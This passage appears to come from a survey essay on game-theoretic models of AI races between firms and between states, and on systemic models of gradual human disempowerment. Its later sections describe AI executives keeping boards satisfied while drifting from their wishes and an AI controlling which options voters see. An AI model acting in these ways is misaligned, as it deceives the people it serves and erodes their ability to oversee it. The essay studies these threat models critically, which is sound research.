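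Whether safety research can end the race therefore depends on how sharply the danger rises just beyond what researchers know how to make safe. If the danger rises gradually, research may make the race less risky without giving either firm a reason to leave it.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies see each other's released models, but not always the ones still in development. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a model and deploying it. A company that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond.

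Suppose each firm paces until it sees its rival race, and then races forever. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable, because the cheating firm keeps its lead even after its rival starts to race. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits for the example.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

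The units of time are arbitrary, but firms that face a hazard of 0.6 have to discover cheating about seven times as fast as firms that face 0.9. If the lag is longer than the limit, both firms would still be better off if both paced, but each gains by secretly racing. Martin's prisoner's dilemma describes this case well.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag. Embedding them is Amodei's first step, and Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. But the evaluators would deter secret racing only if rivals learned what they found, so those who check a company's safety practices and keep its progress confidential would not deter it.

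In the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues, public information about capabilities could increase the danger. In this game, developers can respond to what they see, so openness helps them hold each other to a slower pace. But it does not guarantee that they will choose that pace, because racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so the assumption is too optimistic. A firm that raced in secret could expose both firms to danger before its rival knew there was a race.

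### How much each force adds to the speed

Fudenberg and Koh chose their numbers to illustrate the equilibria. Gan instead tries to measure what drives three labs to race, although the labs in his model set their speed once and cannot react to each other. His measure is the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard of the period. A lab accepts the delay only if this value is above a hurdle:

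$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{discounting}} + \underbrace{(N-1)\,r}_{\text{shared hazard}} + \underbrace{\kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi}_{\text{contest}}$$

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The second term arises because a lab counts only 1/N of the hazard its speed adds, but the whole loss from waiting.

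In Gan's main scenario, r is 0.25 per cent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. With that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, made up of 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.5 for the shared hazard and 7.5 for the contest. If a rule bound every lab, only discounting would count, so the industry would accept a month of delay for one thirty-third of the safety benefit that a lab would require without the rule.

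Two forces make racing more dangerous than the common rule, and they reinforce each other. The labs compete for a prize that depends on speed, and each lab ignores part of the hazard it adds. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent when both forces operate, 33 per cent with only the contest, and 12 per cent with only the ignored hazard. Under the common rule it is about 6 per cent, or 4 per cent if every lab also spends a quarter of its computing power on safety.

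The contest's 7.5 per cent is what the other two forces leave unexplained, not a measurement of how labs compete, because Gan fitted κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the hurdle is only 1.7 per cent a month, and the contest contributes a little under 1 per cent. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed.

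Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about how labs respond to better safety research. In Gan's model, if such research became 25 per cent more productive and labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But delaying then removes less hazard, so the labs speed up, raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Gan's labs have no safety threshold at which they could stop and wait for each other.

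This bears on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. Unless the results are published or otherwise shared, the audits would not shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

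Gan calculates that if one lab alone cut its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one under the common rule.

### If safety depends on the developers

The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. In practice, AI companies do much of the safety research themselves, and they need capable models to study. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time, whereas current models are a "gold mine of insight".

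If he is right, safety research may slow down when capabilities stop advancing. In the example, if the hazard stays at 0.9 and g falls below 0.1, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Pacing would then work only if the companies used the extra time for safety research. Each might prefer to leave that research to the other, since a higher threshold protects both.

### If the firms disagree about the danger

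Both firms in the model know the hazard and can see where the threshold is, but real developers may not agree on either. Gan considers two scenarios, with a 75 and a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, and cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures measure somewhat different things, but they suggest how far apart two companies' estimates could be.

Pacing ends if even one firm is optimistic enough to prefer racing, because a firm at the threshold can always secure at least the racing payoff, whatever its rival does. Suppose one firm thinks the hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.4. The first values pacing at 0.4 and racing at 0.345, but the second values racing at 0.417, so it races. Evaluators who helped companies agree on the hazard could therefore matter as much as those who detect cheating.

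### If a disaster means more than lost profit

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. At a constant hazard of 0.4, they choose to race despite a 33 per cent chance of disaster in each unit of time, which makes an eventual disaster certain. Firms that are patient enough can also cooperate by taking turns to race ahead, which is riskier than pacing.

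Fudenberg and Koh point out that the firms would be more careful if they counted any of the harm to others. In the example with a hazard of 0.4, suppose each firm also treated a disaster as an extra loss of 0.15, a little over a third of the value it places on pacing. Racing would then be worth about 0.399, slightly less than pacing. Leaders who fear for their own lives presumably count a disaster as a far larger loss, but investors may not let them act on it. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown.

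### If other developers keep racing

With only two firms, nobody else can overtake them while they pace. Suppose a third developer is 0.1 behind and always races. If g is 0.5, it reaches the threshold in 0.2 units of time and then pushes the frontier past that threshold, whatever the other two do. An agreement between the leaders can therefore last only about as long as the third developer takes to catch up.

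Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, may earn little from being ahead, so the threat of losing future profits would do less to restrain them. They may also catch up faster than Fudenberg and Koh's model allows, since in that model a follower can never advance faster than a leader that is racing. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Willison notes that Anthropic had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" before the employees published their letter.

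A rule that also bound these developers could make pacing last longer, but it could shut out newcomers, as critics of the slowdown fear. Neither model can settle that dispute, because neither includes customers, prices or firms that have yet to enter the market. A rule limited to one country would leave foreign developers free to race. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

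## Rival states and the choice between sabotage, preemption and moratorium

Researchers also model the competition between governments, usually the United States and China, to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly every cognitive task. They model it as very different games. In one, each government threatens to sabotage the other's projects. In another, each rushes to deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so. In a third, both may prefer a moratorium.

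All three start from the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate the rest.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain such an advantage, and that this threat would discourage both sides from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the one attacked could still retaliate.

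*Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies superintelligence, describes how a state could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down.

The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They consider sabotage feasible because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security.

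In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable and doubt that MAIM has any of them. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim knows whom to strike back at. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM a state would stop a rival's project before it succeeded, rather than retaliate afterward. The state would therefore not need to survive a first strike, and its threat could work even if nobody could prove who had carried out the sabotage.

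This answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but a threat to stop a project deters only if it is likely to work. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and its project costs 10. If sabotage stops the project 80 per cent of the time and does no other damage, going ahead is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, while giving up is worth 0. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to deter this state.

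The MIRI essay expresses doubt that sabotage can be so reliable. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay's author had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them. Saboteurs could also punish a state for going ahead by attacking other targets. If successful sabotage came with damage worth 20 elsewhere, going ahead in the example would be worth −6, but attacks on other targets are more likely to start a wider war.

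Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if a rival continues. The rival might choose less risky methods, or divert money from research to protection. They add that if it hardened its data centres and refused inspections, others would learn that its intentions were hostile. That inference is less certain than they suggest, because a country might protect its data centres only to prevent theft.

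### Red lines and escalation

For MAIM to work, both sides have to know which projects would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state approaches superintelligence in steps too small to justify a response. According to the MIRI essay, the plan for inspections is circular, because states are supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

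Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, whereas a recursion could begin gradually inside a company that already uses AI for much of its research. The MIRI essay therefore recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

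Sabotage could also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race itself, which would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM. They expect agreed steps and better communication to make those attacks less likely. This is plausible, but it depends on rivals agreeing on the steps before a crisis.

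### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race that ends when one state deploys AGI. The AGI is worth V if it is aligned, which happens with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The leader pays I to deploy, and the follower gets a share S of the value of an aligned AGI. Their expected payoffs are

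$$\text{leader: } (1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I \qquad \text{follower: } S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

Both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Suppose π is 0.6, D is 200, I is 10 and the follower gets no share. Leading is better than following if V is above 10/0.6, or about 17. But the leader makes a gain only if V is above (10 + 0.4 × 200)/0.6 = 150.

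Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If V is 100, the leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −80, so each state rushes to deploy first. Doubling D to 400 leaves the lower threshold at 17 and raises the upper one to about 283, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone.

In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back can expect to avoid disaster, so Tan sets the value of waiting at about 0. With the original numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is above 150, and this threshold rises with D. If π, the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, is only 0.1, the enemy could probably strike back, and the threshold is 1,900.

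The follower in the AGI race has no second strike, because an aligned AGI would let the leader dominate the follower and a misaligned one would ruin both states, whichever built it. If a misaligned AGI harmed only its builder, the disaster term would no longer cancel out, and a state would again deploy only for a prize above 150.

Tan's result also depends on the assumption that a state's rival will deploy if the state does not. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than the leader's −30. Suppose that when both rush, each has an even chance of being first and so expects −55. A state then does better to rush if its rival rushes, since waiting would give it −80, but does better to wait if its rival waits. This is an assurance game, in which a state should wait if it is more than about 45 per cent sure that its rival will too. Tan justifies the assumption by starting the model after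 the race has begun, but states that can still influence each other may be able to avoid rushing.

A state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has a 0.6 chance of being aligned and its rival's only 0.5, and it counts a disaster as a loss of 200, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 0.1 × 200 = 20. Deploying lowers its payoff by only 10, so the state would prefer to deploy first even if AGI had no other value. This reason grows stronger as the loss from disaster increases.

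Tan's remedies are to make whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the harm and to share the prize. In the example with equal precautions, the follower would have to receive at least about 47 per cent of the prize for the suicide region to disappear. A credible threat of sabotage could work much like liability, because only the state that tried to deploy would be sabotaged. If that state expected to lose 50 from sabotage, the lower threshold would rise from 17 to 100.

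### When each side would rather pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model states that each choose between racing and pausing. Racing has a safety level of 0.85, so a state that wins by racing causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time. Pausing has a safety level of 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, and a disaster is worth −C to both. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, when it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, when the winner takes everything.

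If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability, the amount of safety it gives up.

Suppose Δ and σ are both 0.1 and C is 1. If both sides pause, the leader wins 73 per cent of the time and the laggard 27 per cent. If only the leader races, its chance rises to 92 per cent, but the risk of disaster outweighs the gain, so it prefers a mutual pause whatever the value of W. If only the laggard races, its chance rises to 62 per cent. The laggard prefers a mutual pause only if W is below about 0.53. When W is 1, racing alone is worth 0.44 to the laggard and a mutual pause is worth 0.27. When W is 0.4, the values are 0.66 and 0.71.

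Each state's choice also depends on what it would do against a rival that races.

| Winner's advantage W | Leader | Laggard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Always pauses | Always pauses | Both pause |
| 0.14 to 0.38 | Always pauses | Does what the leader does | Both pause |
| 0.38 to 0.53 | Does what the laggard does | Does what the leader does | Both pause or both race |
| Above 0.53 | Does what the laggard does | Always races | Both race |

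When W is 1, both states would be better off if both paused, but only the laggard has an incentive to break an agreement to pause. It would keep the agreement if it thought a disaster was at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Fear of disaster can therefore stop this race, although it has no effect in Tan's model. Both models assume a disaster would hurt everyone, but a state that holds back in Tan's model does not lower the risk, while here the risk disappears if both states pause.

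Roussel and colleagues argue that states are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the government safety institutes that followed. These are good evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence that governments would give up a possible advantage, since signing a declaration does not require them to.

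When both states "pause" in their model, one still wins, but with full precautions. Under a ban that stopped anyone from building superintelligence, neither state would get the value of a safe win, and the thresholds would change.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a stricter pause, in which nobody builds superintelligence and both sides get 0. If one side builds it alone, that side gains v with probability 1 − p and loses d in a disaster with probability p. Building alone is worse than a mutual pause when

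$$p > \frac{v}{v+d}$$

Above this threshold, the game is an assurance game. The threshold is 50 per cent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm a side would suffer by losing the race does not affect the threshold, because neither side loses when both pause.

One reader objected that leaders might value winning as much as they fear disaster, for example if they hoped superintelligence would save them from ageing. The threshold would then be close to 50 per cent, and the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma under many estimates of the risk.

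*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the premises of those who favour racing. If superintelligence would be militarily decisive and states care most about survival, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They therefore regard the contest as a problem of trust. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a race model includes risks that accumulate over time.

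Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing would leave less time to study each generation of AI. If development were twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to use systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replaced them. Faster AI could also make nuclear war more likely, for example by helping a state locate its rival's missiles and submarines.

To reflect such risks, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. The payoffs then match those in the first game between careful and fast developers, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Their case against racing therefore also relies on doubts about the prize and on the claim that each state can influence whether the other races.

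### How decisive is a lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would let a state dominate a rival one step behind. A state might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and a rival could prevent that by stealing or distilling the leader's models. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country with well-protected nuclear weapons could still retaliate against a state with better AI.

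Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, W is close to 1 in the moratorium model, and the follower's share S is close to 0 in Tan's. If a lead brings only a moderate advantage, both states in the moratorium example pause, and AGI has to be worth more before states in Tan's model rush to deploy it. Neither state then has much reason to risk war by sabotaging the other. Evidence about how quickly automated research widens a lead would matter for all three models.

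A leading state could also try to convince its rival that it would not abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game, in which the rival may attack early because it fears what the leader will do later. This commitment problem also arises between humans and AI systems. A promise alone would do little, so in the model the leader's signal can change what the leader would gain by exploiting its advantage.

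### What each side can see

In a November 2026 article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In an assurance game, however, restraint is rational only for a state that expects the other to hold back too. Wagman (2026) makes this point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* and proposes a pact that would not require trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

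In the moratorium model, the two states may need different amounts of confidence that the other will pause. With W at 0.45 in the example, the leader should pause if it thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that the laggard will, while the laggard needs to be about 65 per cent sure that the leader will. If the United States is ahead, an agreement would therefore depend more on China being able to inspect American projects than on the United States being able to inspect Chinese ones.

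Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is more pessimistic about how well states could see each other's progress under MAIM. Both claims could be true, since inspectors who enter by agreement should see more than spies. But the laggard in the example needs the inspectors' access before it can safely agree to pause.

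### Can the United States afford to slow down?

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, by Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought (October 2026), argues that it can. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and considers this a more durable advantage than a few months' lead in research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

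On these figures, an American lab could match its Chinese rival's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security or running AI for customers. Even if both countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China. Parrack also argues that a slower pace might prevent setbacks such as OpenAI's forced pauses, and give companies time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could copy much of the American research lead.

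The same advantage could make an agreement harder. If the leader's capability gap in the moratorium example grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the laggard joins a pause only when W is below about 0.41, down from 0.53. If W is 1, the leader still pauses but the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The laggard then wins about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if it pauses.

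In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. He argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the moratorium model, such a threat or a promise to share the benefits would help if it made racing less attractive to China.

### Who decides for a state?

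All of these models treat each country as a single player, but private companies build most frontier AI. The MIRI essay suggests that a government might let its companies continue because it fears any intervention would lose the race. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every four years and may neglect longer-term national interests. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an agreement might look like weakness at home even if it made the country safer.

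Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its computing power while the United States could not. Parrack's estimate implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If four American labs split the country's ninefold advantage equally and China put everything into one project, each lab would have 2.25 times as much computing power as that project and do research about 1.5 times as fast. With ten equal labs, each would have less computing power than the Chinese project.

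## Systemic models of how humans lose influence without any AI seeking power

Systemic models describe what happens when many actors, rather than two or three, each make choices that are sensible for them. Some researchers argue that people could lose control of their economies and governments this way, even if no AI ever plans a takeover.

### The production web

Andrew Critch described an early model of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's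 alone.

Critch's main example is a "production web". Companies buy software to help their managers, and it becomes good enough to replace them. Automated companies decide and trade faster, so the others have to automate too or fall behind. The automated companies increasingly deal with each other, until together they can build and run almost anything without outside help. Their products are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard for regulators to prove harm. By the time people realise that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually, the companies use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

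In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way. Critch compares competition to a control loop, which corrects deviations as a thermostat does. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that does not, so automation continues.

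Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, argues that roles and market structure, such as monopolies, unions and regulation, explain these processes better than the choices of particular firms do. If so, fixing one company's AI would achieve little, because a rival could take that company's place. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as aligning individual systems. But his stories do not prove that the process is robust, since he chose their endings.

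### Would aligned assistants prevent it?

In the comments on the post, Christiano objected that a company run by an aligned AI would also automate, trade and invest efficiently, but use the proceeds as its shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He concluded that the AI systems in the story must be badly misaligned.

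Critch replied that an automated chief executive might begin by consulting its board regularly. The board would find that these meetings slowed the company down and tell the AI to skip them, even if the AI warned that its decisions would match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards would fail to agree to do so. Christiano considers an AI that keeps its board satisfied while moving further from what the board really wants a standard case of misalignment.

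Christiano and Critch disagree partly about what to call the failure and partly about how much companies would gain by neglecting human values. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while regularly consulting people, while the other grows by 12 per cent without doing so. After ten years, the faster company accounts for about 54 per cent of their combined size. If the rates are 50 and 100 per cent, its share is about 95 per cent. Christiano thought the long-run loss from preserving human values would be tiny. Critch agreed, but expected the advantage of ignoring them to be large early on, when it could determine who survived.

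Another participant pointed out that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power. If those governments had honest AI advisers, they would learn of the danger and could force companies to slow down. Critch still put the chance of human extinction this century through such a race at 10 per cent or more. By 2024, he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. These figures are his judgements and can't be calculated from the production-web story.

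### Failures among AI systems that each do their job

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among groups of AI systems into three types.

In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together. For example, two self-driving cars meet on a narrow road, both trying to avoid a crash. If one pulls to its left and the other to its right, they end up on the same side and collide.

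Conflict involves agents with different goals. If each fishing company has an AI that maximises its catch, the companies may together deplete the fish stock, even though every company would prefer a limit that applied to all.

Collusion is when parties cooperate although people want them to compete. For example, two shops' pricing programs might learn that neither gains by undercutting the other, and keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

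Aligning each AI with its owner would not reliably prevent these failures. The fishing companies' programs are doing what their owners asked, and the shopkeepers may be pleased with the high prices. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend testing AI systems in groups, since developers mostly test them alone. These examples support Critch's claim that systems that each behave well can cause harm together, but they do not answer the objection that owners and governments would notice a growing disaster and step in.

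### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because the systems cannot work without people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Companies supply coffee, for example, because customers have money to buy it, and most customers have money because someone needs their work.

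Governments need workers to tax, officials to apply the law and soldiers who will obey orders. Suppose a government values a repressive policy as much as 5 units of revenue, but the policy makes workers produce 20 per cent less. If taxes on workers bring in 80 of the government's 100 units of revenue, the policy costs it 16. If those taxes bring in only 10 because AI companies pay the rest, the policy costs it 2 and becomes worthwhile. AI police and soldiers would also remove the risk that human ones refuse an order.

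Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison has exceptions such as Norway, which earns a great deal from oil but remains a healthy democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, so institutions built while a state still needs its people may outlast that need.

Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems could weaken this limit by producing and spreading ideas themselves. One early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists published its conversations, which then became training data for other models. A few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Sydney did little harm, but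 it spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt AI substitutes because companies and states compete, developers can copy an AI far faster than anyone can train a person, and employers face fewer rules and taxes when they use AI. Expectations can also speed adoption. If students avoid a profession because they think AI will take it over, employers will run short of people and turn to AI sooner.

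### How a loss in one system spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and culture can work against people as well as for them. People might hope to use the state to protect their place in the economy, or culture to restrain the state. But tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to shape both policy and public attitudes.

If a government taxes AI profits and shares out the money, people can live without wages, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reason to care about citizens. Such a tax could replace lost income, but it would also make government revenue depend on AI, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

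Feedback between the economy and politics can make a loss of human influence larger without making it total. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and half of every loss in the economy passes to politics and half of every loss in politics passes back. The total economic loss is then 10 + 2.5 + 0.625 and so on, which levels off at about 13 points. If 90 per cent passes each way, it levels off at about 53. If all of it passes, the loss keeps growing until people have no influence left. The argument for a complete loss therefore depends on strong feedback, or on new losses continuing to arise in each system.

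*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates how losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture amplify each other. A simulation can show what would follow from these effects, but researchers need real data to learn how strong they are.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see that they are losing influence may organise, strike, vote or rebel. In the example, resistance that cut the share passed on from 90 to 50 per cent would reduce the final loss from 53 points to 13. Jedlička also expects serious social conflict before advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and fear of losing control could likewise change how a society adopts AI.

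The letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to slow development is a sign that some people do push back. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that people will be passive, but they expect resistance to become less effective as strikes lose their force and governments get better at predicting protests. People therefore have more leverage if they act while institutions still need them.

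### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, measure the loss of human influence using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

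In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. In the model, people can lose agency in three ways.

The first is disenfranchisement, in which people lose their place, so fewer have a say. If two members leave and nobody replaces them, each remaining member has more power, and two people can now decide for everyone.

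The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems become members. If they replace the five members one at a time, the ten minimal coalitions change as follows.

| AI members | Only humans | Humans and AI | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI member takes one fifth of the votes but reduces the number of all-human minimal coalitions from ten to four. With three AI members, people can no longer decide anything without an AI vote. The size of a minimal coalition stays at three, so an auditor who tracked only size would miss the change.

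The third route is agenda control, in which an AI chooses the options that people see. Suppose all five members are human again and there are three proposals. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. In a vote between two proposals, A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. An AI that picks the final pair can therefore make any of the three proposals win. The members vote freely, and all ten minimal coalitions in the final vote consist only of humans.

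In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle route because people would not know about the options an AI had left out. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) points out that political scientists have studied the same power among people since the 1960s.

The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. The committee could reach it while two people still had votes, if its three AI members were copies that always voted alike and so were in effect one member with a permanent majority. But a human dictator would also fit the description, as would five people who decide only by unanimous vote. An auditor therefore has to know who is in the coalition as well as how many such coalitions there are.

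The counts also do not show whether a loss is permanent. Boudreaux argues that it might be, because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many linked institutions would be difficult.

### What happens to the owners?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the people who own the capital. Competition does not force them to give that capital to their AI systems, because an owner can let an aligned AI invest it without supervision and still keep the returns. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them.

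Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would have truthful advisers and strong reasons to keep control, and they would be few enough to make a deal. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

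Ownership may not protect owners forever. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs had their own interests, whereas an aligned AI investing for a landowner would not be a rival. The example is therefore most relevant if AI systems can own property or control it against their owners' wishes.

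For people who don't own AI, it may matter little whether power passes to AI or to its owners. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, whoever controls it has the stronger bargaining position, and other people depend on how much those owners care about them. Economic growth would make it easier to support everyone, but it would not give an indifferent owner a reason to do so. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though the country was getting richer.

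### Relative and absolute loss

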